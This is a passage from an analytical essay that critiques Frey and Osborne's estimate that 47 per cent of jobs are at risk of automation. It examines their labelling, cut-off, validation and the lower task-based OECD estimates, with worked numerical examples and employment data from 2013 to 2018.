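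Estimates for poorer countries were high. Chang and Huynh built on the American ratings and estimated, according to Lippolis, that 56 per cent of employment in five South-East Asian countries was at high risk. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* put the share of jobs susceptible to automation in the developing world at two-thirds. Since the ratings ignore wages, such figures are likely to mislead most where labour is cheapest. Chang and Huynh expected low wages to hold automation back.

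The World Bank tried to correct for slower adoption. Its background paper assumed that rich countries would take 30 years to automate all the jobs at risk, and that poorer countries would take longer. The Bank did not explain how it calculated its adjusted figures from these delays, so Lippolis reconstructed the calculation. If automation proceeds at a steady pace, the share of at-risk jobs automated after 30 years is 30 divided by the total years needed to automate them all.

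| Income group | Extra delay (years) | Years to automate all at-risk jobs | Share automated after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Upper-middle | 11.71 | 41.71 | 72% |
| Lower-middle | 18.57 | 48.57 | 62% |
| Low | 28 | 58 | 52% |

Bolivia, a lower-middle-income country, had 61 per cent of its jobs at risk. Taking 62 per cent of that gives 38 per cent, the adjusted figure the Bank published.

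Lippolis found little support for the inputs. The background paper attributed a time frame of "around 2 to 3 decades" to Frey and Osborne, who had written "a decade or two". With 20 years instead of 30, Bolivia's figure falls to 32 per cent. The delays came from research on how long countries take to start using a new invention, which is weak evidence of how long it takes to replace every worker in an occupation. The correction was meant to make the figure more cautious, but it turned an estimate of feasibility into a forecast of adoption, because it assumed that every job at risk will eventually go and that only the date is uncertain.

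### Frey's account, and who was to blame

Osborne and Frey wrote in 2018, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They said that they had given no timeline, and had neither intended nor suggested the "employment apocalypse" that people often took the 47 per cent figure to imply. They argued that this figure was not extraordinary, because the share of American workers in agriculture had fallen from over 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent by 2018. They thought a similar assessment made in 1900 would probably have produced a similar figure.

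The comparison with farming counters the apocalyptic reading, because Americans who would have farmed found other work. But that change took about a century. If automating the 47 per cent of jobs could take that long, the figure is much less urgent than it was in the 2013 paper, which suggested a decade or two. Frey and Osborne's statement that they gave no timeline is also hard to accept, because they had called their own scale a rough timeline.

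Frey has also used the word "prediction" himself. Asked in 2020 whether he stood by the research, he told the New Statesman, "I'm confident that it's the most methodologically solid prediction out there." In the same interview he distinguished jobs at higher risk from jobs that employers will automate, which he said depends on businesses' appetite for automation and on social, political and economic factors. His own institution, the Oxford Martin School, wrote in *Robot-proof* (2019) that the paper had "made a startling prediction about the future of work". By 2025 Frey described the project more modestly, as an attempt to update the way economists divide work between people and computers. He told an interviewer for SuperDataScience's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* that he and Osborne had not expected the "media storm".

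Some critics changed the claim. *Oops* (2022), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, reported an estimate that 47 per cent of jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years". It then put the words "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed" in quotation marks, though they do not appear in Frey and Osborne's paper. It also cited the growth of total US employment as evidence against the figure. That is a fair reply to a prediction of mass unemployment, but Frey and Osborne had not made that prediction.

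The 20-year timeframe, however, came from Frey and Osborne. Anyone who expected the technology to be ready by the early 2030s had read them correctly, and it is reasonable to hold them to that date. They share the blame for the belief that employers would actually replace the workers, since they denied forecasting this but also wrote that it was likely. Readers were mostly responsible for the belief that half the workforce would end up unemployed, although the paper points them towards it by opening with Keynes on technological unemployment and with the recent "jobless growth". The abstract also contributed by giving 47 per cent as the share of employment "at risk" without mentioning costs, regulation or new jobs.

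## Is the method behind the figure sound?

The 47 per cent figure depends most on two simple choices. Frey and Osborne labelled occupations either 0 or 1, and they counted every job with a probability above 0.7. Other reasonable choices change the figure by tens of percentage points, whereas replacing the Gaussian process with a simpler classifier changes it by six or seven. The most thorough critics, University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland, examined the method stage by stage. They called it "problematic and opaque" and concluded that its probabilities were too high.

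### The labels

The Oxford group gave accountants and auditors a 1, meaning fully automatable. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for the occupation. Some are mechanical, such as checking inventory against ledger entries. But the list also includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials about regulation, and designing record-keeping systems. Coelli and Borland found it hard to see how anyone who had read it could have agreed on a 1.

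They also objected that the experts were told to assume big data was available. The group gave a 1 to thirteen non-routine cognitive occupations, including cost estimators, market research analysts and tax examiners. Twelve of the thirteen score average or above average on O\*NET for "getting information". Collecting data is part of these jobs, so the experts were assuming away some of the work they were supposed to judge.

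Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the experts' opinions. A label of 1 could mean that all the experts agreed, or only that most did. Coelli and Borland also suspected that technologists overrate technology, much as surgeons have overrated their own treatments, though they had no direct evidence about these experts.

In a larger survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked 101 robotics experts, 200 AI experts and 473 readers of The Conversation which of the same 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation in the next two decades. The robotics experts chose 29.0 on average and the AI experts 31.1, compared with the Oxford group's 37. The experts were also more cautious than the readers, whose median matched the Oxford figure. They chose fewer occupations than the Oxford group even though Walsh's question allowed for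 twenty years of progress, while the Oxford group was judging existing equipment. Walsh did not refit the classifier to the new labels. Labelling fewer occupations as automatable would probably lower the 47 per cent, but the size of the change depends on which occupations switch and how many people work in them.

Frey and Osborne defend their method by saying they labelled only the occupations they were most confident about, which should limit subjective bias. The American Action Forum replied that this merely selects the jobs on which everyone agrees, and everyone may be wrong in the same direction. Frey and Osborne's confidence about accountants is also doubtful. In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) asked 35 experts in Austria, 21 from machine learning and AI and 14 from other industries, whether algorithms or robots would take over an occupation's characteristic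 tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. For accountants, 63 per cent said yes, so more than a third rejected a condition weaker than full automation.

Mistakes in the labels can spread, because later researchers have reused them. In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini based their estimate for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on the same expert assessment. They put only 14 per cent of jobs at high risk, but that figure is not an independent check on the labels.

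### Dexterity and the bottlenecks

If dexterity is a bottleneck, occupations that need more of it should be harder to automate. Frey and Osborne sketched this relationship, with the probability of automation falling from telemarketers to boilermakers to surgeons. In their results, however, the probability rises with the dexterity an occupation needs.

| O\*NET variable | Average: low risk | Average: medium risk | Average: high risk | Difference by hand label | Difference by model probability |
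|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 | +0.26 | +1.07 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 | −0.02 | +0.42 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 | −1.00 | −1.60 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 | −0.91 | −1.24 |

The averages are from Frey and Osborne and use a 100-point scale. The last two columns come from Coelli and Borland's regressions, which use O\*NET's original scale, where manual dexterity averages 1.8 among the 70 labelled occupations. "Difference by hand label" is the gap between occupations labelled 1 and those labelled 0. For the three perception and manipulation variables, this gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. "Difference by model probability" is the gap between occupations to which the model assigns a probability of 1 and those to which it assigns 0. This gap is positive for all three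 variables, so the model gives higher probabilities to jobs with more of the supposed bottleneck.

These comparisons make the problem look worse than it is. Jobs that need deft hands tend to need little originality or persuasion, and the model may rate them as automatable for that reason. Coelli and Borland ran a fairer test that holds the other scores constant, a logistic regression of the 70 labels on all nine variables. An extra point of manual dexterity lowered the probability of an "automatable" label by 14 percentage points, and an extra point for cramped work spaces lowered it by 17.5. Two of the three variables therefore behave like bottlenecks. Finger dexterity still has the wrong sign, and so does negotiation, although 70 occupations are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping variables reliably.

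Coelli and Borland raise a deeper objection in a footnote. A real bottleneck should be enough to prevent automation by itself. If a robot cannot reach the pipe, it cannot replace the plumber, even if the job rarely requires originality. Even a flexible model can learn this rule only from labels that follow it. The Oxford group labelled sewing machine operators, sheet metal workers and electronics assemblers 1, meaning automatable, so the model learned that skilled handwork offers little protection. Coelli and Borland also traced the fault to the labels, since it remained with two simpler classifiers. If it is a fault, it makes the headline figure too high, because the high-risk group includes so many manual jobs.

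The choice of variables is also open to question. Coelli and Borland suggested that writing, design or complex problem-solving would have measured creative intelligence as well as originality and fine arts did, and Frey and Osborne did not explain their choice in detail. Some individual job ratings also look odd. Brandes and Wattenhofer, who inferred probabilities for single tasks from the job ratings, singled out the 96 per cent rating for compensation and benefits managers as suspicious.

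### What the validation tested

The AUC of 0.894 measures agreement with the researchers' labels, whether or not those labels are right, and it depends only on the order of the occupations. If every probability between 0.6 and 0.7 rose above 0.7 and the order stayed the same, the AUC would not change, but the share of jobs at high risk would jump. A high AUC is therefore evidence for the ranking but little evidence for the 47 per cent. Osborne and Frey argued in 2018 that predicting held-out labels was the only reasonable way to choose between their model and the OECD's, and that their success supported the model's confident ratings. Predicting held-out labels is a good test of which model reproduces the labels better. Frey and Osborne had also compared their classifiers by log-likelihood, which penalises misplaced confidence, but they again used the hand labels as the standard.

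Frey and Osborne offered the 100 random splits as evidence of stability. On a slide for a talk, Osborne wrote that the result suggested "insensitivity to the choice of the 70". The splits do show that the model's performance doesn't depend on any handful of labels. But both halves always came from the same clear-cut cases, labelled by the same people, so the test cannot show how the model would perform with another panel's labels or on harder occupations.

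The American Action Forum set all 70 labels beside the final probabilities. In six occupations the two fall on opposite sides of one half.

| Occupation | Hand label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Hunters and trappers | 0 | 0.77 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | 0.69 |
| Transport, storage and distribution managers | 0 | 0.59 |
| Judicial law clerks | 1 | 0.41 |
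| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 |

With the cut-off at 0.7, the model left seven of the 37 occupations that the experts had labelled 1 out of the high-risk group and put two of the 33 labelled 0 into it. It therefore classed slightly fewer occupations as high-risk than the experts had labelled 1.

Frey and Osborne argue that the model can correct mistaken labels. Yet in the AUC test, every conflict with a label counts against the model. The two positions are compatible if most labels are right, but then outside evidence is needed to tell a corrected label from a mistaken rating. As evidence about waiters, Osborne and Frey cited the restaurant chain Eatsa in April 2018, six months after it had closed five of its seven restaurants (Maze, 2017, *Eatsa closes all but 2 locations*). The company said it had expanded too quickly. According to Business Insider, it shut its San Francisco restaurants in July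 2019, behind on the rent, and became a restaurant software business. A commercial failure does not prove that the technology failed, but Eatsa is poor evidence that the experts were wrong about waiters. Only 18 per cent of Stephany and Lorenz's experts expected machines to take over much of a waiter's work within ten years.

### Why the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1

Few of the 702 occupations have probabilities near 0.5. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which still uses the ratings, gives their mean as 0.5 and their standard deviation as 0.38. The standard deviation would be 0.29 if the ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.5 if half were exactly 0 and half exactly 1.

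The method tends to group occupations near probabilities of 0 and 1. The model learned only from labels of 0 and 1, and fitting it raises the automatability score f for occupations similar to those labelled 1 and lowers it for occupations similar to those labelled 0. The logistic function then compresses differences at both ends. Raising f from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.10. Occupations with quite different scores therefore end up close together near 0 or 1, and only those with f close to zero stay in the middle. Both clusters are large because the labels were almost evenly divided.

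Coelli and Borland concluded that the U-shape was much more likely to be an artefact of the method than a sign of two waves of automation. Osborne and Frey replied to critics that the shape reflects the model's confidence. If so, the gap in the middle means that few of the model's predictions about occupations are uncertain. That gives no reason to expect technical progress to pause.

Stephany and Lorenz showed how much the form of the labels affects the headline figure. They first kept only the 45 occupations on which at least three-quarters of their experts agreed, and labelled each 0 or 1. They linked these labels to survey data on what individual workers do and fitted two binary models, which put 45 and 46 per cent of Austrian workers above a 0.7 probability of automation. They then used the share of experts who had said yes as the label, so that accountants, for example, counted as 0.63.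 This "fractional" model put only 12 per cent of workers above 0.7. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed.

The fractional model also included the occupations on which the experts disagreed, so the comparison changes two things. But when Stephany and Lorenz relaxed the three-quarters rule towards a simple majority, the binary results changed only slightly. Rounding opinions to 0 or 1 therefore seems to account for most of the difference. They argued that rounding also explains why other researchers' estimates were so far below 47 per cent, which those researchers had attributed to variation in tasks within occupations.

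This does not show that 12 per cent is correct. A fractional score of 0.65 means that roughly 65 per cent of experts would say the occupation could be automated, while a binary score of 0.95 means that the occupation resembles those that experts agreed could be automated. Neither score measures how often attempts to automate jobs succeed. The 0.7 cut-off also means something different in each model, so the two headline figures are not comparable.

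### The cut-off

Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share with different cut-offs. They also fitted two logistic models to the Oxford labels, one linear and one with squared terms and some interactions.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Linear logistic model | Non-linear logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
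| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |

The share at 0.7 is 48.2 per cent instead of 47 because these figures leave out the self-employed. Both logistic models give a higher share at 0.7, so the Gaussian process did not inflate the headline figure. The cut-off matters more, because with the original probabilities a different one could as easily have changed "about half of jobs" to "nearly two-thirds" or "under a third".

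A probability-weighted sum avoids the cut-off by counting part of each occupation's jobs instead of all or none of them. It multiplies the number of jobs in each occupation by the occupation's probability and adds up the results. If the probabilities are right, the total is the expected number of automatable jobs. In the imaginary economy of ticket clerks, van drivers, lift repairers and midwives, this is 400 × 0.92 + 150 × 0.73 + 200 × 0.55 + 250 × 0.05, or 600 jobs out of 1,000, compared with 550 under the cut-off.

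The weighted sum is also less sensitive to clustering. Suppose half of all jobs have a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The high-risk share and the weighted sum are both 50 per cent. If every job has a probability of 0.5, the weighted sum is still 50 per cent, but the high-risk share is zero.

For the real economy, Coelli and Borland give the share of jobs above each cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95, at intervals of 0.05. These shares are enough to set a minimum for the weighted sum of the probabilities. If each job's probability is taken to be the highest cut-off it passes, and every job below 0.5 is counted as zero, the sum is 52 per cent. The actual sum must be higher. The choice of 0.7 as the cut-off was arbitrary, but it produced a lower headline figure than Frey and Osborne's own probabilities would have given without any cut-off.

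Comparisons between places can remain valid despite moderate errors in the ratings. *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (2017) calculated each American city's expected impact as a weighted sum of the probabilities. The finding in its title held until the researchers added errors of about 0.15 to the probabilities. But a weighted sum cannot correct a bias that affects all the labels.

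### A later redesign

Osborne later helped redesign the exercise in a way that meets several of these objections. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) collected 4,599 ratings of single tasks from 156 experts, who used four grades from "not automatable today" to "completely automatable today". The researchers chose 70 occupations to be representative, whereas the 2013 list consisted of occupations that Frey and Osborne were confident about labelling. They also explained how they combined the ratings, using a statistical method that estimates each expert's reliability from how closely that expert agrees with the others.

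With these changes, most work activities fell in the middle of the scale, and the experts' ratings were hard to predict. The best model came within half a grade of the combined rating 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for guessing the average for every activity. These percentages are not comparable with the AUC of 2013, but the small improvement over guessing suggests that the earlier success was partly due to the choice of clear-cut cases.

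The redesign left unclear how automatable manual work is. Duckworth and colleagues' model rated physical and manual activities as the most automatable of nine broad kinds, at 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 4. But among the activities where the model's ratings most exceeded the experts', they found several that require dexterity. The experts rated connecting electrical components 1.0, the lowest possible score, while the model rated it 2.69.

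Stephany and Lorenz's experts were much more doubtful about machines doing physical work. Only 3 per cent expected machines to take over much of a cook's work within ten years, and only 24 per cent an electrician's, compared with 90 per cent for a contact centre clerk's. The two studies differ partly because the Austrian experts had to consider what employers and customers would accept, while Duckworth and colleagues asked only whether the technology existed. Both studies rated clerical work as highly automatable and teaching as much less so, in line with the 2013 ratings. They disagree about manual jobs, which make up a large part of the 47 per cent.

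## Do machines replace whole jobs or only some of their tasks?

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. All retail salespersons received 0.92, whether they restocked shelves or advised customers on hearing aids. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that machines usually take over particular tasks, and that people with the same job title often do different ones. They estimated the risk for each worker instead, and found that only 9 per cent of American workers were at or above the 0.7 cut-off.

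Earlier research supported their premise. David Autor and Michael Handel had found that tasks differed greatly between workers in the same occupation. Alexandra Spitz-Oener had found that workplaces adjusted to computers mainly by changing what people in each occupation did, and to a lesser extent by shifting employment between occupations.

Arntz and colleagues gave two examples from a survey of American workers. Bookkeeping clerks have a rating of 0.98, but only 24 per cent of them do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespersons have a rating of 0.92, and only 4 per cent of them work this way. Bookkeepers seem to differ from one another, so a single rating may suit some of them and not others. But if 96 per cent of salespeople work with colleagues or customers, they are much alike in this respect, and the example is an objection to the 0.92 rating itself.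 Frey and Osborne could reply that contact with customers does not by itself require much social intelligence.

### Estimating the risk for each worker

Arntz and colleagues based their estimate on the OECD's survey of adult skills (PIAAC), which asks people in many countries what they do at work. They first had to link each American in the survey to a 2013 score. The data recorded occupations only in broad groups, so a worker's group could include several of the 702 occupations. They gave each worker every score that might apply, weighting them equally at first.

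They then estimated how the scores vary with what workers reported:

y_ij = β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + … + β_N x_iN + ε_ij

In this equation, y_ij is the jth possible score for worker i, each x is a characteristic of that worker or job, each β is the effect of that characteristic, and ε is the part that the characteristics do not explain. A transformation keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. They then gave more weight to the possible scores close to each worker's prediction and estimated the equation again, repeating this until the weights settled. They used the final equation to predict the risk for every American worker and for workers in 20 other countries.

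The predicted risk of automation was lower for people whose jobs required more education, more cooperation with colleagues or more time influencing others. It was higher for people who spent more time selling, exchanging information or using their fingers and hands.

Suppose that ten people work in an occupation that Frey and Osborne rated 0.9. Suppose also that the automatability score f falls by 0.4 for each day a week on which a person works in a group, and by 0.3 for each day with face-to-face contact:

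f = 2.2 − 0.4 × group days − 0.3 × contact days

The logistic function converts f into a probability, as in the 2013 paper. The numbers are invented.

| Worker | Group days | Contact days | f | Probability | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 | Yes |
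| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | No |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | −0.1 | 0.48 | No |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | −1.3 | 0.21 | No |

Frey and Osborne would have counted all ten workers as high risk. When each worker's risk is estimated separately, only five stay above 0.7. The estimate can also rise: someone in an occupation rated low risk may get a higher probability than the occupation did if they work alone and rarely meet anyone.

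Arntz and colleagues estimated that an average of 9 per cent of workers across the 21 countries were at high risk, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. In every country, the risk was highest for people with little education and low incomes. They agreed with Frey and Osborne on this point.

### The OECD's 14 per cent

Nedelkoska and Quintini stayed closer to the 2013 method. They used the Oxford group's original labels and chose the survey questions that most resembled the engineering bottlenecks. They fitted their model to the Canadian part of the survey because its much more detailed occupation codes let them identify the labelled occupations more exactly. They then used the model to predict the risk of automation for individual workers in 32 countries.

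They put 14 per cent of jobs across the 32 countries at high risk of automation, or more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor (2018). A further 32 per cent of jobs had a probability of automation between 0.5 and 0.7. The New Statesman reported that the high-risk share was 10 per cent in the United States and 12 per cent in Britain.

According to the OECD's *Ensuring good jobs for all*, people in this second group are likely to keep their jobs but see them change significantly, because machines will take over some of the tasks. The labels do not support that interpretation, because the Oxford group judged whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks. A probability of 0.6 therefore expresses uncertainty about whether the whole job is automatable, not the share of it that machines can do.

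The two groups together make up 46 per cent of jobs, and people drew opposite conclusions from them. In *The future of work*, the OECD contrasted its 14 per cent with Frey and Osborne's "close to 50%" and called a large fall in employment unlikely. The Economist ran the headline *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation*. The 46 per cent is close to Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent only because it uses a lower cut-off. With that cut-off, their figure would have been about 64 per cent.

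Estimates for single countries depend heavily on the model. Nedelkoska and Quintini's high-risk shares ranged from 6.5 per cent in Norway to 34.6 per cent in Slovakia, according to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021). Arntz and colleagues had used the same international survey but found almost no difference between the two countries, with Norway about one percentage point above the United States and Slovakia about two. The two models' similar figures for the United States, 9 and 10 per cent, are therefore weak evidence of how reliable either model is.

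### Frey's reply, and what explains the gap

In a 2020 interview with the New Statesman, Frey defended his own estimate as the most methodologically solid one available and said the OECD's study was no improvement on it. He said the OECD had started from the Oxford data and attributed its lower figure to variation within occupations. This was the paper's key argument, but "they don't show a single plot or figure on that," he said. Frey said he had raised this with the OECD and had not heard back.

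In slides for a 2019 conference, Nedelkoska and Quintini compared Canada with the other countries and found that differences in tasks within occupations mattered as much as differences in the mix of occupations. But this shows how clerks' tasks, for example, differ between countries, while Frey was asking whether clerks in the same country differ enough to bring the estimate down from 47 per cent to 10.

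The survey differs from Frey and Osborne's employment data, so part of the gap between the two headline estimates might have nothing to do with tasks. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, predicted risk for individuals instead of occupations and held everything else constant, the American high-risk share fell from 38 to 9 per cent. On these figures, this change accounts for 29 of the 38 percentage points between the headline estimates. Policy Network suggests this is because workers in the same occupation specialise in different niches that are hard to automate.

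But the fall to 9 per cent does not mean that the average job is safer. Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to the 2013 scores, so its predictions should have roughly the same average. The model mainly changes the spread. Most of the 2013 scores were close to 0 or 1, while the predictions for individuals are nearer the middle, so fewer of them pass 0.7. This could reflect real differences between workers, or it could happen because the model cannot distinguish between occupations, which would push its predictions for all workers towards the average.

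Coelli and Borland think the second cause is the main one, although they are among Frey and Osborne's strongest critics. They point out that the survey data distinguish only 39 broad groups of occupations and cover a fixed list of tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides 0.74 and home health aides 0.39. If a survey puts equal numbers of both into one group and its questions cannot separate them, the model will predict about 0.57 for all of them. The personal care aides then drop out of the high-risk share, even if they all do the same work. Coelli and Borland make this argument in a footnote and cite their own unpublished paper on Australian jobs as evidence.

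A result from the accountancy firm PwC supports them. Lippolis reports that PwC rebuilt Arntz and colleagues' dataset, tried different sets of predictors, and found that "the more predictive the model", the more jobs it put at high risk. This would happen if weak predictors had been pulling the estimates towards the middle. PwC's own estimates of the share of jobs at high risk ranged from 20–25 per cent in some East Asian and Nordic economies to over 40 per cent in parts of Eastern Europe.

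However, broad occupation groups cannot fully explain the low estimates, because Nedelkoska and Quintini used detailed occupation codes for Canada and still arrived at a low figure. In *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, Pouliakas (2018) used highly detailed job descriptions and put about 14 per cent of EU workers at very high risk. These estimates still depend on how well the survey questions capture what makes a job hard to automate. Arntz and colleagues cite a study by Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes, who used a different method and put 15 per cent of German jobs at risk.

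Lippolis raised a more basic problem, which is that the Oxford experts judged occupations, not individual workers. They might have given a bookkeeper who meets clients every day the same label as one who never does. The models learn mainly from differences between occupations, such as the low scores of those with a lot of group work, and then apply the same differences to people within one occupation. Lippolis was also puzzled that Arntz and colleagues' predictors included personal and economic characteristics such as gender and income, which don't affect whether a machine is technically able to do the work.

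Arntz and colleagues are probably right that one rating cannot fit everyone in an occupation, but they have not shown that this lowers the share of jobs at high risk to 9 per cent. Frey's criticism of the lower estimates is fair, but it does not fix the problems with the labels and cut-off used in his own estimate.

### What happens to the rest of the job

Even if machines can do only part of most jobs, employment may fall, because an employer who needs half as much of each worker's time may keep only half the workers. None of the estimates accounts for this, or for the opposite possibility that automating part of a job leads employers to hire more people.

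Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that machines replace only some of a job's tasks. Most work combines several tasks that all have to go well. When a machine makes some of them cheaper or more reliable, the others become more valuable, because each hour spent on them now produces more. Economists call such tasks *complements*. Frey and Osborne's production function has the same feature.

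One of Autor's examples is the bank teller, whose work he and his co-authors had listed in 2003 among the routine tasks computers would take over. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers an American branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling other services. This outcome depended on banks wanting more branches, so if customers stop visiting them, the same machines will reduce the total number of tellers.

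Autor thought that complementarity helps some workers and hurts others. Workers benefit if they can do the tasks that remain, but a builder who can use only a shovel, and not an excavator, is likely to lose. Wages also rise less if many other people can do the remaining tasks, since newcomers compete for the work. Frey describes such a case when he compares generative AI with satellite navigation.

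In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separated several effects of technology on the demand for labour. In the *displacement effect*, machines take over tasks people used to do. In the *productivity effect*, lower costs lead customers to buy more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. In the *reinstatement effect*, technology creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Displacement resembles the destruction effect in Frey and Osborne's paper, but reinstatement differs from their capitalisation effect because it requires new kinds of work, not just more hiring in productive industries.

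Imagine a bookkeeping firm with 100 clients, each of whom needs ten hours of work a month. Software then takes over four of the ten hours.

| Case | Clients | Hours per client | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Displacement only | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Lower fees attract some new clients | 130 | 6 | 780 |
| Lower fees attract many new clients | 200 | 6 | 1,200 |
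| Some new clients, and two hours of a new task | 130 | 8 | 1,040 |

Without new tasks, the firm needs about 167 clients to keep all its staff busy. If its fees fall by 40 per cent, in line with the hours, the number of clients has to rise by 67 per cent. That may happen if many small businesses had gone without a bookkeeper because of the cost, but it is unlikely if nearly every business already has one. In the last case, the firm uses the software's output to advise clients on their spending. This new task brings the total back above 1,000 hours, but the existing bookkeepers keep their jobs only if they can give such advice.

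The table also shows why a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. If the software costs nearly as much as the four hours of labor it saves, the firm still gains a little by buying it but cannot cut its fees by much. It therefore attracts few new clients, and the total stays near 600 hours. Acemoglu and Restrepo called such inventions "so-so" technologies. They estimated that displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced in the United States in the four decades after 1947, but that displacement accelerated and reinstatement weakened over the next three decades.

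Research on earlier technologies has found both gains and losses in employment. Arntz and colleagues cite an estimate by their co-author Terry Gregory and others that computerisation created a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010, partly because regions that automated routine work became more competitive. They also cite Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found that industrial robots did not reduce total working hours across industries in 17 countries. But the OECD cites an earlier study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that employment and wages suffered in the parts of the United States most exposed to robots. Some of the gains from competitiveness may also be matched by losses elsewhere. If the bookkeeping firm wins its new clients from a rival, the software still reduces the total hours of bookkeeping work.

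A German example suggests that workers who stay in their occupation can often learn the new tasks on the job. When Germany added computer-controlled cutting machines to its apprenticeships for machine operators, people who had already qualified had no formal training in them. Arntz and colleagues report that only those who later switched occupation lost out. The workers most likely to need training tend to get the least. In Nedelkoska and Quintini's data, people in fully automatable jobs received 30 hours less training a year.

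## Did employment fall in the occupations said to be at risk?

Employment in these occupations mostly did not fall. In the United States, it grew by about 7.4 per cent between 2013 and 2018 in the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high risk, and by 10.9 per cent in the rest. Most researchers who looked at other periods and countries also found that the riskier occupations lagged behind. It is much harder to say whether machines caused the lag.

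### What a fair test would be

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, so checking whether 47 per cent of jobs vanished would not test their claim. Coelli and Borland set a more lenient test. If technology has an important influence on employment, and the ratings correctly rank occupations by how easily machines could take them over, highly rated occupations should grow more slowly than others. The rating need not be a strong influence on growth, but it should help to explain which occupations grew.

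Even this test can mislead. The ratings could be right about the technology and still fail the test if employers have not yet bought it. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, a review of such measures, warns that predictions which ignore the practicalities of deployment can be hard to falsify. The ratings could also pass for the wrong reason, for example if firms moved highly rated jobs abroad. A pass would support the ranking of occupations but not any estimate of how many jobs could be automated, since the same ranking is compatible with 20 per cent or 60 per cent.

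### American occupations from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland used official employment figures for 701 of the 702 occupations, all except hunters and trappers, which the figures do not cover. They calculated how much employment in each occupation had grown over the five years and fitted regressions to see how growth varied with the rating. They weighted each occupation by its 2013 employment, so cashiers affected the results far more than watch repairers.

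| What the regression includes | Gap in growth between ratings of 1 and 0 (percentage points) | p-value | Variation in growth explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | −6.59 | 0.006 | 2.4% |
| Rating, plus routine and manual categories | −2.69 | 0.345 | 8.4% |
| Routine and manual categories only | – | – | 8.2% |
| Rating, plus an index of routine tasks | −1.59 | 0.704 | 5.4% |

With the rating as its only explanatory variable, the regression predicts growth of 13.0 per cent for an occupation rated 0 and 6.4 per cent for one rated 1. If the ratings had nothing to do with growth, the probability of finding a gap at least this large by chance (the p-value) would be 6 in 1,000, so the relationship is probably real. But the ratings account for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations.

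Coelli and Borland then added the four categories from Autor and colleagues' grid, so that the regression compared jobs within the same category, such as clerical jobs with other clerical jobs. The gap shrank to 2.69 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three.

If a clerical job and a personal service job are both rated 0.9, the regression based on the rating alone predicts growth of 7.1 per cent for each. When the categories are added, it predicts 1.2 per cent for the clerical job and 11.5 per cent for the service job. Employment in routine cognitive work, such as that of clerks and cashiers, grew by only about 1 per cent over the five years, while employment in the other three categories grew by 11 or 12 per cent.

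Frey and Osborne had also rated most routine cognitive jobs high risk, so much of their apparent success comes from a pattern that the 2003 model already predicted. They differed most from that model on non-routine manual work, where they rated about half of all jobs high risk. Up to 2018, employment in that category grew as fast as in professional and managerial work, so the 2003 model fits the figures better there.

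The most striking case is personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne rated 0.74 but whose number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. The high-risk group held a little over 60 million jobs, so this one occupation accounted for more than one percentage point of the group's 7.4 per cent growth. The rating could still be right about the technology, because the number of aides also depends on how many people need care and who pays for it, but it was a poor guide to choosing a career.

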